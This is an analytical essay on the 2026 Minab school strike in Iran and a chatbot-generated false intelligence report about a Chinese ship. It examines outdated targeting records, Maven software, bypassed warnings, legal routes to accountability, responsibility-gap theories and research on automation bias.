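On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials found the error shortly before the boarding.

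The US government has not published a full account of either case, and most of the officials who described them to reporters did not give their names. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest account of the strike and relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* attributes matching findings to Bloomberg, so the two articles probably rest on the same interviews. CNN reported separately, and many other outlets have summarised its reporting. A claim that appears in half a dozen places may therefore come from two or three people.

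The number of deaths is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News compares two other counts. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, and Amnesty International put the total at 156, including 120 children.

### An old record of a changed building

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary, was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the site had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and these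 pictures were commercially available.

The American military's record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. In March, two people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated information. The information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to CNN's report, which KSL carried as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

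At first it was unclear whether the missiles had hit Central Command's intended target. One person told the Washington Post that the building was an approved target, identified as a factory. Another said the target list included an arms depot in the same area, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake or officials had taken the school for the depot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried both accounts on 11 March. Later accounts suggest that the cause was a wrong record rather than a stray missile, but they do not mention a factory, so it is still unclear what the record listed as the building's use.

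At least one American analyst had noticed that the site had changed, and in 2019 logged remarks about it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The Los Angeles Times mentions only that the analyst noted modifications to the site, while Straight Arrow News, summarising CNN, suggests that the analyst had seen a school behind a fence. If so, the military had a record of the school for more than six years, in a system that the people choosing targets would not see.

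Nobody has reported whether the analyst also told a colleague. Logging a concern can feel like handing it to someone else, so responsibility diffusion may have played a part. But the analyst may also have followed the correct procedure and had no power to change the main record. The result was a shared-source miss for everyone who later relied on that record.

### Warnings that records needed review

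CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. The records came from MIDB, an older database, and MARS, a newer one that uses AI and will eventually replace it. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

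Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, another summary of CNN's report, writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had not updated every record before the war began. They started with mobile and higher-threat targets, which left many fixed sites unverified.

That order was partly reasonable, because a mobile missile launcher can move overnight. But the error at Minab was in the site's recorded use, and its recorded position was still correct.

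One of CNN's sources called the intelligence "obviously old info". The same source, quoted in Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, said military officials "knew within days how the mistake happened".

### From Maven to approval

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site and other possible targets into Maven, software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site was among the resulting recommended targets for the first day.

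They also said that Maven had shortened the time needed to prepare target lists. In past conflicts, staff spent hours on these lists, partly to assess how each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, staff did much of this work in several minutes. That figure covers preparing the lists, not the whole review of any one building.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing the school, because many people worked at the same time and had prepared the target lists before the strikes began. Former military leaders told the news site Semafor that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of 24 July, published by the Office of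 Senator Tim Kaine (2026), also refers to "preselected lists of targets".

Some of the planning may still have happened during the campaign. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. But the missiles hit the school within the first few hours, and no public account gives the time someone last examined the target.

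Civilian-harm specialists could have provided another check. They map the civilian buildings around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less risky ways to strike. Their reviews had become routine in recent years, though they were not mandatory. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists these reviews among several improvements to American targeting, along with using more than one intelligence source and confirming before approval that a target is a lawful military objective.

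No such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, leaving fewer than 20 people across several of them, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site also went unreviewed because of a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations, so more staff alone might not have led to a review.

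Senior commanders then approved the strikes. The public accounts do not name the person who approved this one or describe what that person, the imagery specialist, the lawyer or the launch crew looked at. Bloomberg's finding that "outdated imagery" contributed suggests that somebody may have consulted old images.

### What staff expected of Maven

Officials involved in the investigation said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

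Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. But they added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. Because Maven combines more than 150 data sources, an analyst who has never read the contract could easily assume that it also compares them. Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version did not do this, or did not do it well enough.

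If staff assumed the record was current because no alert appeared, they made an omission error. Palantir's statement is compatible with that, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended.

### Weighing the explanations

The wrong classification was a necessary cause of the attack, since the later accounts give no reason for it other than the building's supposed military use. But the error does not explain why commanders went ahead despite warnings in some records about the age of the information.

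The choice of speed explains more of that. A recent satellite picture would probably have been enough to identify the school, because it had looked like one since at least 2018. Suppose 400 of 1,000 records carried a warning and an analyst needed an hour to check each one. Twenty analysts could have finished in two and a half eight-hour shifts. (The 400 records, the hour and the twenty analysts are invented.) Commanders could also have postponed the strikes on the flagged buildings to a later day and struck the rest on schedule.

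The planners wanted to move quickly so that they could damage Iran's forces before Iran could retaliate. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* quotes an Army report that describes the Iranian attacks on American bases at that time as the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War. A commander who expected this had good reason to attack missile and drone sites quickly, but much less reason to strike a building based on a decade-old record without checking it again.

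The warnings may also have been too common to attract attention. If much of the list relied on old intelligence, a flag on the Minab record would not have made it stand out from hundreds of others. That would help explain why commanders set the warnings aside, but CNN's sources described a deliberate choice and did not say commanders had overlooked them.

The staffing cuts made it less likely that anyone would look for civilians. If a specialist needs two hours per target, a team of ten could review 1,000 targets in about five weeks, while one person would need about a year. In practice a full team would have concentrated on some targets, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about Minab. The school operated openly, so it is fairly likely that the team would have found it by mapping the area, if the team had been part of the planning.

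The evidence for over-reliance on Maven is less specific. Officials say some staff relied on it too much, but nobody has publicly identified a person who skipped a check on this building because Maven raised no alert. The explanation also fits poorly with CNN's report, because commanders who set aside a correct automated warning were not trusting automation too much. Both accounts could be true if different people saw different screens. For example, the warnings may have appeared in the databases but not in the Maven views that other staff used, though no public account explains how the two fit together.

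Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejects the emphasis on software, arguing that military AI currently helps mainly with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site the military had already identified. That is a good reason to doubt that AI mistook the school for a base. But blaming humans does not rule out automation bias, which is itself a human error. Maven's recommendation, or the speed with which it produced lists, may still have discouraged people from looking again.

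Many of the people giving these explanations have a stake in them. Palantir sells the software, commanders may prefer to blame old data, and officials who opposed Hegseth's cuts have a reason to stress them. The evidence is strongest for the wrong record and the decision to use old records without rechecking them, because the CNN and Bloomberg accounts both describe outdated intelligence and time pressure. The cuts removed a check that might have caught the error. Over-reliance on Maven is plausible, but the public evidence does not show how much difference it made.

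### The investigation since March

After a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, the military opened a formal investigation and planned to interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, Michigan Public (2026) reported in March. In June, senators tried to withhold the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon submitted the results (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reported on 1 July that there was still no final official account after more than 120 days.

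For several months, officials described the report as nearly complete. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. The Army report on Port Shuaiba, which CBS News obtained, concerns a different attack.

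Congress may force some disclosure. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Neither version had become law by 17 November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

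A published report might still not explain why the record stayed wrong for so long. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports CNN's finding that the Pentagon had put off an intelligence review of the strike. CNN's own article, carried by KEYT, mentions that officials had asked the DIA to take part in an initial, more superficial review, and suggests that a more thorough one would have helped. Without the more thorough review, investigators may be able to describe what Central Command did with the record but not why the DIA never corrected it.

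### A false report about a ship's cargo

CNN disclosed the other error on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim caused immediate alarm because the United States was then at war with Iran, with the declared aim of keeping it from obtaining nuclear weapons.

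An analyst at Special Operations Command had started with intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

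Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, and they stopped the boarding.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", though the second claim is a guess about how China would have reacted. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack on the ship, but the more detailed summaries describe preparations to intercept and board it. CNN had four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon and the Pacific command did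 not respond to its questions.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The chatbot apparently had access to secret intercepts, which suggests a government system, but it could also have been a commercial model running on a classified network, or the analyst could have pasted in the secret material. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference between government and commercial tools may matter less than it seems. It is also unclear whether the analyst used the same tool both times.

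The larger gap in the public accounts is how officials found the error. The accounts do not reveal who asked for a closer look or why, or whether officials went back to the manifest, questioned the analyst or consulted a specialist in nuclear equipment. Officials may have noticed an implausible claim and then learned about the chatbot, or learned about the chatbot first.

Automation bias probably explains the analyst's mistake. If the manifest plainly described something harmless, accepting the chatbot's answer was a commission error. If the entry was ambiguous and the analyst knew little about nuclear components, the analyst may have had no evidence that contradicted the chatbot. Policy may have contributed too. In January, Hegseth had launched a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between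 US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying their output.

The officers who received the report apparently did not know that a machine had identified the cargo, so automation bias cannot explain why they believed the report. They trusted its format and the organisation that issued it. A reader might have questioned the source of a chatbot's answer, but the standard format made it look like a trained analyst's assessment of the evidence. This resembles uncertainty absorption, except that the report may have omitted the use of AI as well as any doubts about the conclusion.

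### What readers saw and why they looked again

| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | A database entry that nobody had corrected | A chatbot's answer about a cargo manifest |
| What later readers could see | A military classification and, at least for some commanders, warnings about old records | A standard intelligence report, apparently with no sign of the chatbot |
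| Where contrary evidence was | Recent satellite pictures, and an analyst's note in a separate system | Not public; possibly the manifest itself |
| What prompted a second look | Database warnings called for one, but commanders went ahead | Not public |
| Result | More than 150 people killed | Boarding stopped with aircraft already in the air |

The outcome is surprising because commanders in the Minab case seem to have known more about the weakness of their source than the officers preparing to board the ship knew about theirs. The commanders had warnings that some of their records were old, while the officers had a report that looked sound. The warnings did not protect the school because nobody with authority delayed the strike until a better source was available.

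The ship was easier to single out because it was one vessel and the claim about it was new and alarming. Boarding it risked a confrontation with a nuclear power, which gives a commander a strong reason to ask for the evidence again. The school was one of more than 1,000 entries, on a base that already ranked high on the list. The ship report's author was presumably still at work and could answer questions, whereas whoever first classified the Minab site may have left years ago. These differences could explain why the ship report got a second look, but none of CNN's sources is known to have given a reason.

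A boarding party could have opened the containers and found that the report was wrong, though perhaps only after a clash with the crew or the Chinese navy. A Tomahawk crew has no similar chance to discover an error because it never sees the building.

The ship case does not prove that human review works. If officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, that review would probably catch other false reports, although it came very late in this case. But if the error was caught only because one officer happened to ask where the claim came from, a different officer might have let the boarding go ahead.

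## Who answers for an error that many people passed

Nobody has publicly answered for the missile strike on the school at Minab, although many people handled the target beforehand. The law has several ways to assign responsibility, and each requires different proof. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. A state can also owe compensation for a strike in which none of its soldiers committed an offence.

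### Five legal routes

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone planning or approving an attack to take every feasible step beforehand to confirm that the target is a military objective, and this rule binds the United States as customary law. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, describes this as a standard of diligence, not an absolute duty to do everything possible. What is feasible depends on the time, information and staff available. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, finds it hard to reconcile the standard with reliance on years-old data about a fixed site when unclassified pictures showed its civilian use. He argues that Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and approving commander all shared the duty to verify the target, whatever the Defense Intelligence Agency had told them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned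 from the Minab School Strike* extends the duty to the whole targeting process, including stages that use AI decision support.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets a more lenient standard. It requires people using force to tell lawful from unlawful targets in good faith, based on the information they have at the time. But since 2023 it has also required them to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information indicates otherwise. The difference in standards matters when a record is out of date, because an officer can sincerely believe the record and still have failed to take an easy step that would have disproved it.

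Such a failure is a war crime only if a prosecutor can prove that a particular person had a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects". Orenstein thinks a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of this if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. The court would also struggle to hear the case because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran would have to accept its jurisdiction, or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, would have to refer the matter.

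Other courts have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Kumar cites a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The American military, however, generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. In *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, the military-law scholar Cox (2021) concludes that the tribunals' case law includes recklessness, but only under specific, limited conditions.

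Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk. Her inference would be strong against someone who had seen the painted walls and the football pitch, but it is much weaker against someone who never opened a recent picture. That person may have been badly negligent without knowingly taking a risk.

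Command responsibility concerns a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be responsible if he knew or "should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. Orenstein describes the article's test as knowledge or conscious disregard of information, but that is the higher test it sets for civilian superiors. Both tests require a crime by a subordinate. If no analyst, planner or missile crew committed one, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, however poorly he ran his headquarters. He could still be guilty of a crime of his own if he ordered the strike recklessly.

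American service members face charges under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which has no separate list of war crimes. Orenstein, whose conclusion is reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), recommends Article 92 of the code as a more realistic basis for prosecution than the Rome Statute. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a person had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, not that anyone meant to hit a school. The code's murder and manslaughter articles fit targeting errors badly, and Kumar quotes Cox comparing such charges to forcing a square peg through a round hole.

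A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of these prosecutions. Kumar writes that a government responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. It must also prosecute war crimes by its own forces. The Pentagon has sometimes made voluntary payments to families after mistaken strikes, but such payments are not an admission of wrongdoing and are not intended as full reparation.

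### A strike with no guilty person

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example stopped storing rockets six years ago and is now a food market, but the database still lists rockets. The analyst confirms that the folder matches the database, which is all her instructions require. The imagery specialist confirms that a building stands at the recorded position. The lawyer advises on the recorded function, the commander sees no sign of a problem, and a ship's crew fires, killing thirty shoppers. Two days earlier a satellite had photographed the stalls, but nobody had the job of comparing new pictures with old records.

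None of these people knew about the market or consciously risked hitting one, so none committed a war crime, even if recklessness is enough for guilt. The commander therefore cannot be guilty of failing to prevent or punish one. A charge of neglect would probably fail too, because each person did what the job required.

The state has still breached its duty and owes the families reparation. Its forces had the photograph and two days to look at it, so checking was feasible for the organisation, even though no individual had both the photograph and the job of checking it.

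The answer is less clear if the commander's list includes 100 buildings with a warning that their records are old, and his staff tell him that about one such record in twenty is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one record is wrong is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent, and he should expect about five wrong records. If he orders all 100 strikes without further checks, his defence lawyer will point to the 5 per cent risk for each building, while the prosecutor will argue that he should have expected errors somewhere on the list. This commander resembles those in CNN's account of the Iran campaign more closely than the first does, although nobody has published an error rate for the flagged records.

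### The UN findings and the American position

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel set up by the UN Human Rights Council, reported on Minab in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It judged the failure to update the intelligence and verify the building to be reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, a city that Central Command had denied attacking.

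"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report is not binding but could later help a case in an international court.

A prosecutor would face a further difficulty, because the passage on recklessness attributes the awareness to the United States rather than to a person. The analyst who logged changes at the site in 2019 knew something about the building but is not known to have had any part in the strike. Commanders who set warnings aside knew that some records were old, but perhaps not that this one concerned a school. It makes sense to attribute to a state everything its officials knew, but a court trying one officer would normally have to establish what that officer knew.

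The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry spoke of an outdated building record and are not reported to have mentioned a commander. The difference matters because intelligence that a person was present would presumably have been recent, so somebody may have examined the site shortly before the strike and had a better chance to notice the children. The US government could clear this up, but the mission wrote to it three times without a reply, according to the newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

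The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the American government had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, and in July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Shalev reports that in May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, which may be the closest thing to an admission. Rona and *AI, international law, and the Minab test* both write that the United States had acknowledged responsibility, but they may be treating leaked preliminary findings as an official position.

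White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded to the mission's report by saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States does not target civilians. These replies deny a deliberate attack on civilians but do not address the mission's finding that American forces had recklessly failed to check.

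### What happened to the people involved

| Case | Who investigated | Who faced charges | Discipline or clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A military inquiry under Admiral Fogarty | Nobody | None; the defence secretary dropped a letter of censure proposed for the air-warfare adviser |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | An Air Force accident board, then criminal investigators | The F-15 wingman and five officers aboard the AWACS | One AWACS officer acquitted; charges against the others dropped; later administrative penalties |
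| Patriot losses, 2003 | American and British military inquiries | Nobody, on the public record | None on the public record |
| Minab, 2026 | An Army fact-finding inquiry, still unpublished | Nobody, on the public record | None on the public record by early December 2026 |

After the Vincennes inquiry, General Crist wanted to censure the adviser who had not looked at his own display, but Admiral Crowe advised against punishment. Captain Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. In a 1996 settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

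The Air Force went furthest in holding individuals responsible after the Black Hawk shootdown. It charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, then dropped the case. The lead pilot, who had misidentified the helicopters and fired first, testified under immunity. Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS officer who supervised the controllers, was the only person to stand trial, and a court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty in June 1995. The Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, then reviewed the case himself and took both pilots and several AWACS officers off flying duties for at least three years.

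The Patriot entries are the least certain, because the public summaries cover technical and organisational causes, not what happened to individual soldiers. A soldier could have been privately reprimanded without any public record. The Minab entry may also change, because a general from outside the chain of command is leading an investigation. Kumar describes it as an Army Regulation 15-6 inquiry, in which an officer establishes facts and recommends action to a commander. In an October letter quoted by The Straits Times, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers complained of an "apparent lack of action and accountability" over civilian casualties in Iran.

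The 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, fits the same pattern. It killed 42 staff and patients of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024). The military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It imposed what Kumar calls minimal discipline and said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

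In three of the four rows of the table, officers from the service or command that opened fire led the main inquiry and decided whether a case reached a court. The absence of convictions still does not prove that the military protected anyone, because a court should acquit someone who made an understandable mistake.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each official by what he or she contributed, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person knew and could control, and blaming the whole organisation treats the clerk who objected like the manager who ignored her. He allowed ignorance and compulsion as excuses, but not ignorance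 that was the official's own fault. Officials can also be responsible for the structure that made a mistake likely.

Thompson's account fits Minab well. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry spoke of an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. His test means looking separately at the person who left the record uncorrected, the commanders who went ahead despite warnings, and whoever kept the civilian-harm specialists out of the planning. Each could be seriously at fault, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it.

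It also explains why criminal law handles such cases badly. The decision to leave out the specialists may have contributed more to the deaths than anything an analyst did on the day, but it is very different from ordering an attack on a school. Hathaway and Khan, whom Kumar cites, argue that so-called mistakes in war often come from systemic failures that people could have identified and predicted. They discuss both legal responsibility for recklessness and systemic reforms. A prosecution alone might convict one officer but leave the database unchanged.

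### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a new problem in assigning responsibility. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. If the machine changes its own behaviour through learning, its maker and operator may be unable to do either, and it seems unfair to blame them.

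Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He reasoned that a programmer who has warned users about the weapon's limits cannot be blamed for choices it was designed to make for itself. A commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon picks, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths.

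The incidents covered here give the argument little support. Patriot followed written rules, and the British investigators could identify which criteria were too broad. At Minab, the error was an old entry that a person could have corrected, for a site that people approved. Responsibility was hard to assign in both cases, but not because a machine had learned something nobody could foresee. Lavender fits the argument better, if the officers' account is right, because it scored people on patterns that analysts may have been unable to inspect. But officers still chose the cut-off score and decided how thoroughly to check each name.

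The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is based on those choices. A commander who deploys a system he cannot predict has decided to take that risk. The officials who bought it decided which tests to demand, and the state decided how many people would supervise it. Similarly, commentators quoted by Kumar say that a precaution may be beyond a junior commander's authority but within a senior one's, so the duty to obtain information can extend to the top of the chain of command.

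The reply is strongest when the number of errors is predictable. The analyst in the earlier calculation who always deferred to the machine may have done nothing wrong, but whoever designed the process could have foreseen that she would let 500 false flags through.

The reply only partly removes the difficulty. It makes a commander responsible for using a poorly tested system, which is different from being responsible for killing a particular family. If he tested and supervised the system properly and it still did something nobody could have expected, there may be no one to blame. The state could still owe compensation, much as an employer can owe it for an accident that was no manager's fault, but this would not satisfy Sparrow's demand for a responsible person.

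Responsibility also depends on what the vendor's software could do. Bo says platforms like Maven have functions that flag how recent the data are, and argues that failing to configure them correctly would itself breach the duty of precaution. But the Los Angeles Times reports that after the strike, Palantir added functions for finding inconsistencies. If Central Command had a suitable warning and did not use it, the people who set up the system are at fault. If the warning did not exist, more of the fault lies with those who accepted the software without it or assumed it was there.

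### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for blame that falls on the wrong person when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's operator to the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

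The military cases in the table mostly do not fit this pattern, because formal blame more often fell on no one than on the nearest operator. As far as the public record shows, no member of the Vincennes or Patriot crews received a formal punishment. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force tried a supervisor aboard the radar aircraft, a captain, rather than the pilots who fired or the generals responsible for the operation. Four cases are too few to refute Elish, whose own examples were civilian, but they suggest that an armed force may protect its operators as well as its equipment.

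Public blame follows her pattern more closely. Describing the Patriot crew as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology directed attention to the people at the console, although the army had taught them to rely on it and engineers had written the criteria. Something similar could happen over Minab if the final report covers only the Central Command staff who, according to officials, relied too much on Maven, and omits the people who set the pace of the campaign and cut the specialists.

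### What an investigator can prove

Many of these judgments depend on a simple fact, such as whether an officer saw a warning before approving a strike. A prosecutor can argue recklessness if she saw it, but if the warning never reached her screen, the case against her may fail and attention should move to whoever designed the screen.

Without the Aegis tapes from the Vincennes, Fogarty might have believed the several witnesses who agreed that the airliner was descending. The Jerusalem Post reports that investigators of the Minab strike have interviewed service members who took part. But interviews months later are a poor substitute for a recording of what was on the screen.

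The public still does not know exactly what part AI played at Minab. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked whether AI, including Maven, had helped identify the school as a target, and by September the Pentagon had not publicly answered, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Bo, relying on early reporting by the New York Times, thought AI was unlikely to have been the primary cause. By September, officials were telling reporters that the site had gone through Maven. Yet in November ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* quoted Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the armed services committee, as saying there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved in targeting, though she wanted to know for a fact. ABNA24 is an Iranian outlet, so the quotation needs some caution.

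Some of this disagreement may be about what "AI was used" means. It could mean that Maven stored the record, that an algorithm ranked the site, or that a language model summarised the intelligence on it. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the database entry from that day, the software's version and settings, every warning it displayed, and a record of who opened which files. Someone has to save this information at the time. Palantir has changed Maven since February, so rerunning the target could reproduce what staff saw only if the company or the military kept the old version.

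Launch records would also help resolve how many missiles there were. Orenstein, writing in March, described three missile impacts and parents heading to the school after the first, while later accounts mention two missiles. Exact times would show whether anyone could have stopped a later missile after learning about the children.

Bo suggests better decision logs, including audit trails based on blockchain, which makes it hard to alter entries secretly. That would stop someone from rewriting the history of a target, but it would not add information that the system never collected. Even a complete log can prove only that a file was open for 20 seconds, not that the officer read the date on the photograph.

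## Which measures make human checks more likely to catch machine errors

Logs mainly help after an error. Psychologists have also tried several ways to get people to check machines more closely before one occurs, mostly with students in laboratories. Much less evidence comes from working headquarters.

### Personal accountability

People often check more when they expect to explain themselves, but the effect depends on what they expect to explain. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to their flight-simulator task and told students beforehand which part of their performance they would have to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who had to justify how quickly they responded or how well they kept the marker on its moving target showed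 no such improvement. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts accountability, which helps, with knowing more about AI, which does not reliably reduce automation bias.

If a headquarters asks its staff every evening how many targets they approved but never how they verified them, it is probably using the wrong kind of accountability.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots, telling them they were accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable for their flights. The same could be true of officers. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they reanalyzed the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

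The evidence is also limited. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, one of which was the 2000 study. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat-identification task and an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced errors there too. But an authority figure was present in the earlier research, and most experiments were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts after the supervisor leaves.

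Wilkins had 40 people share resources with a software partner in a game. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was collecting no data. The two groups differed on three of 11 measures, but people who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. The game contained no machine errors to catch. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes a similar experiment of the same size, reports that accountable participants took more time.

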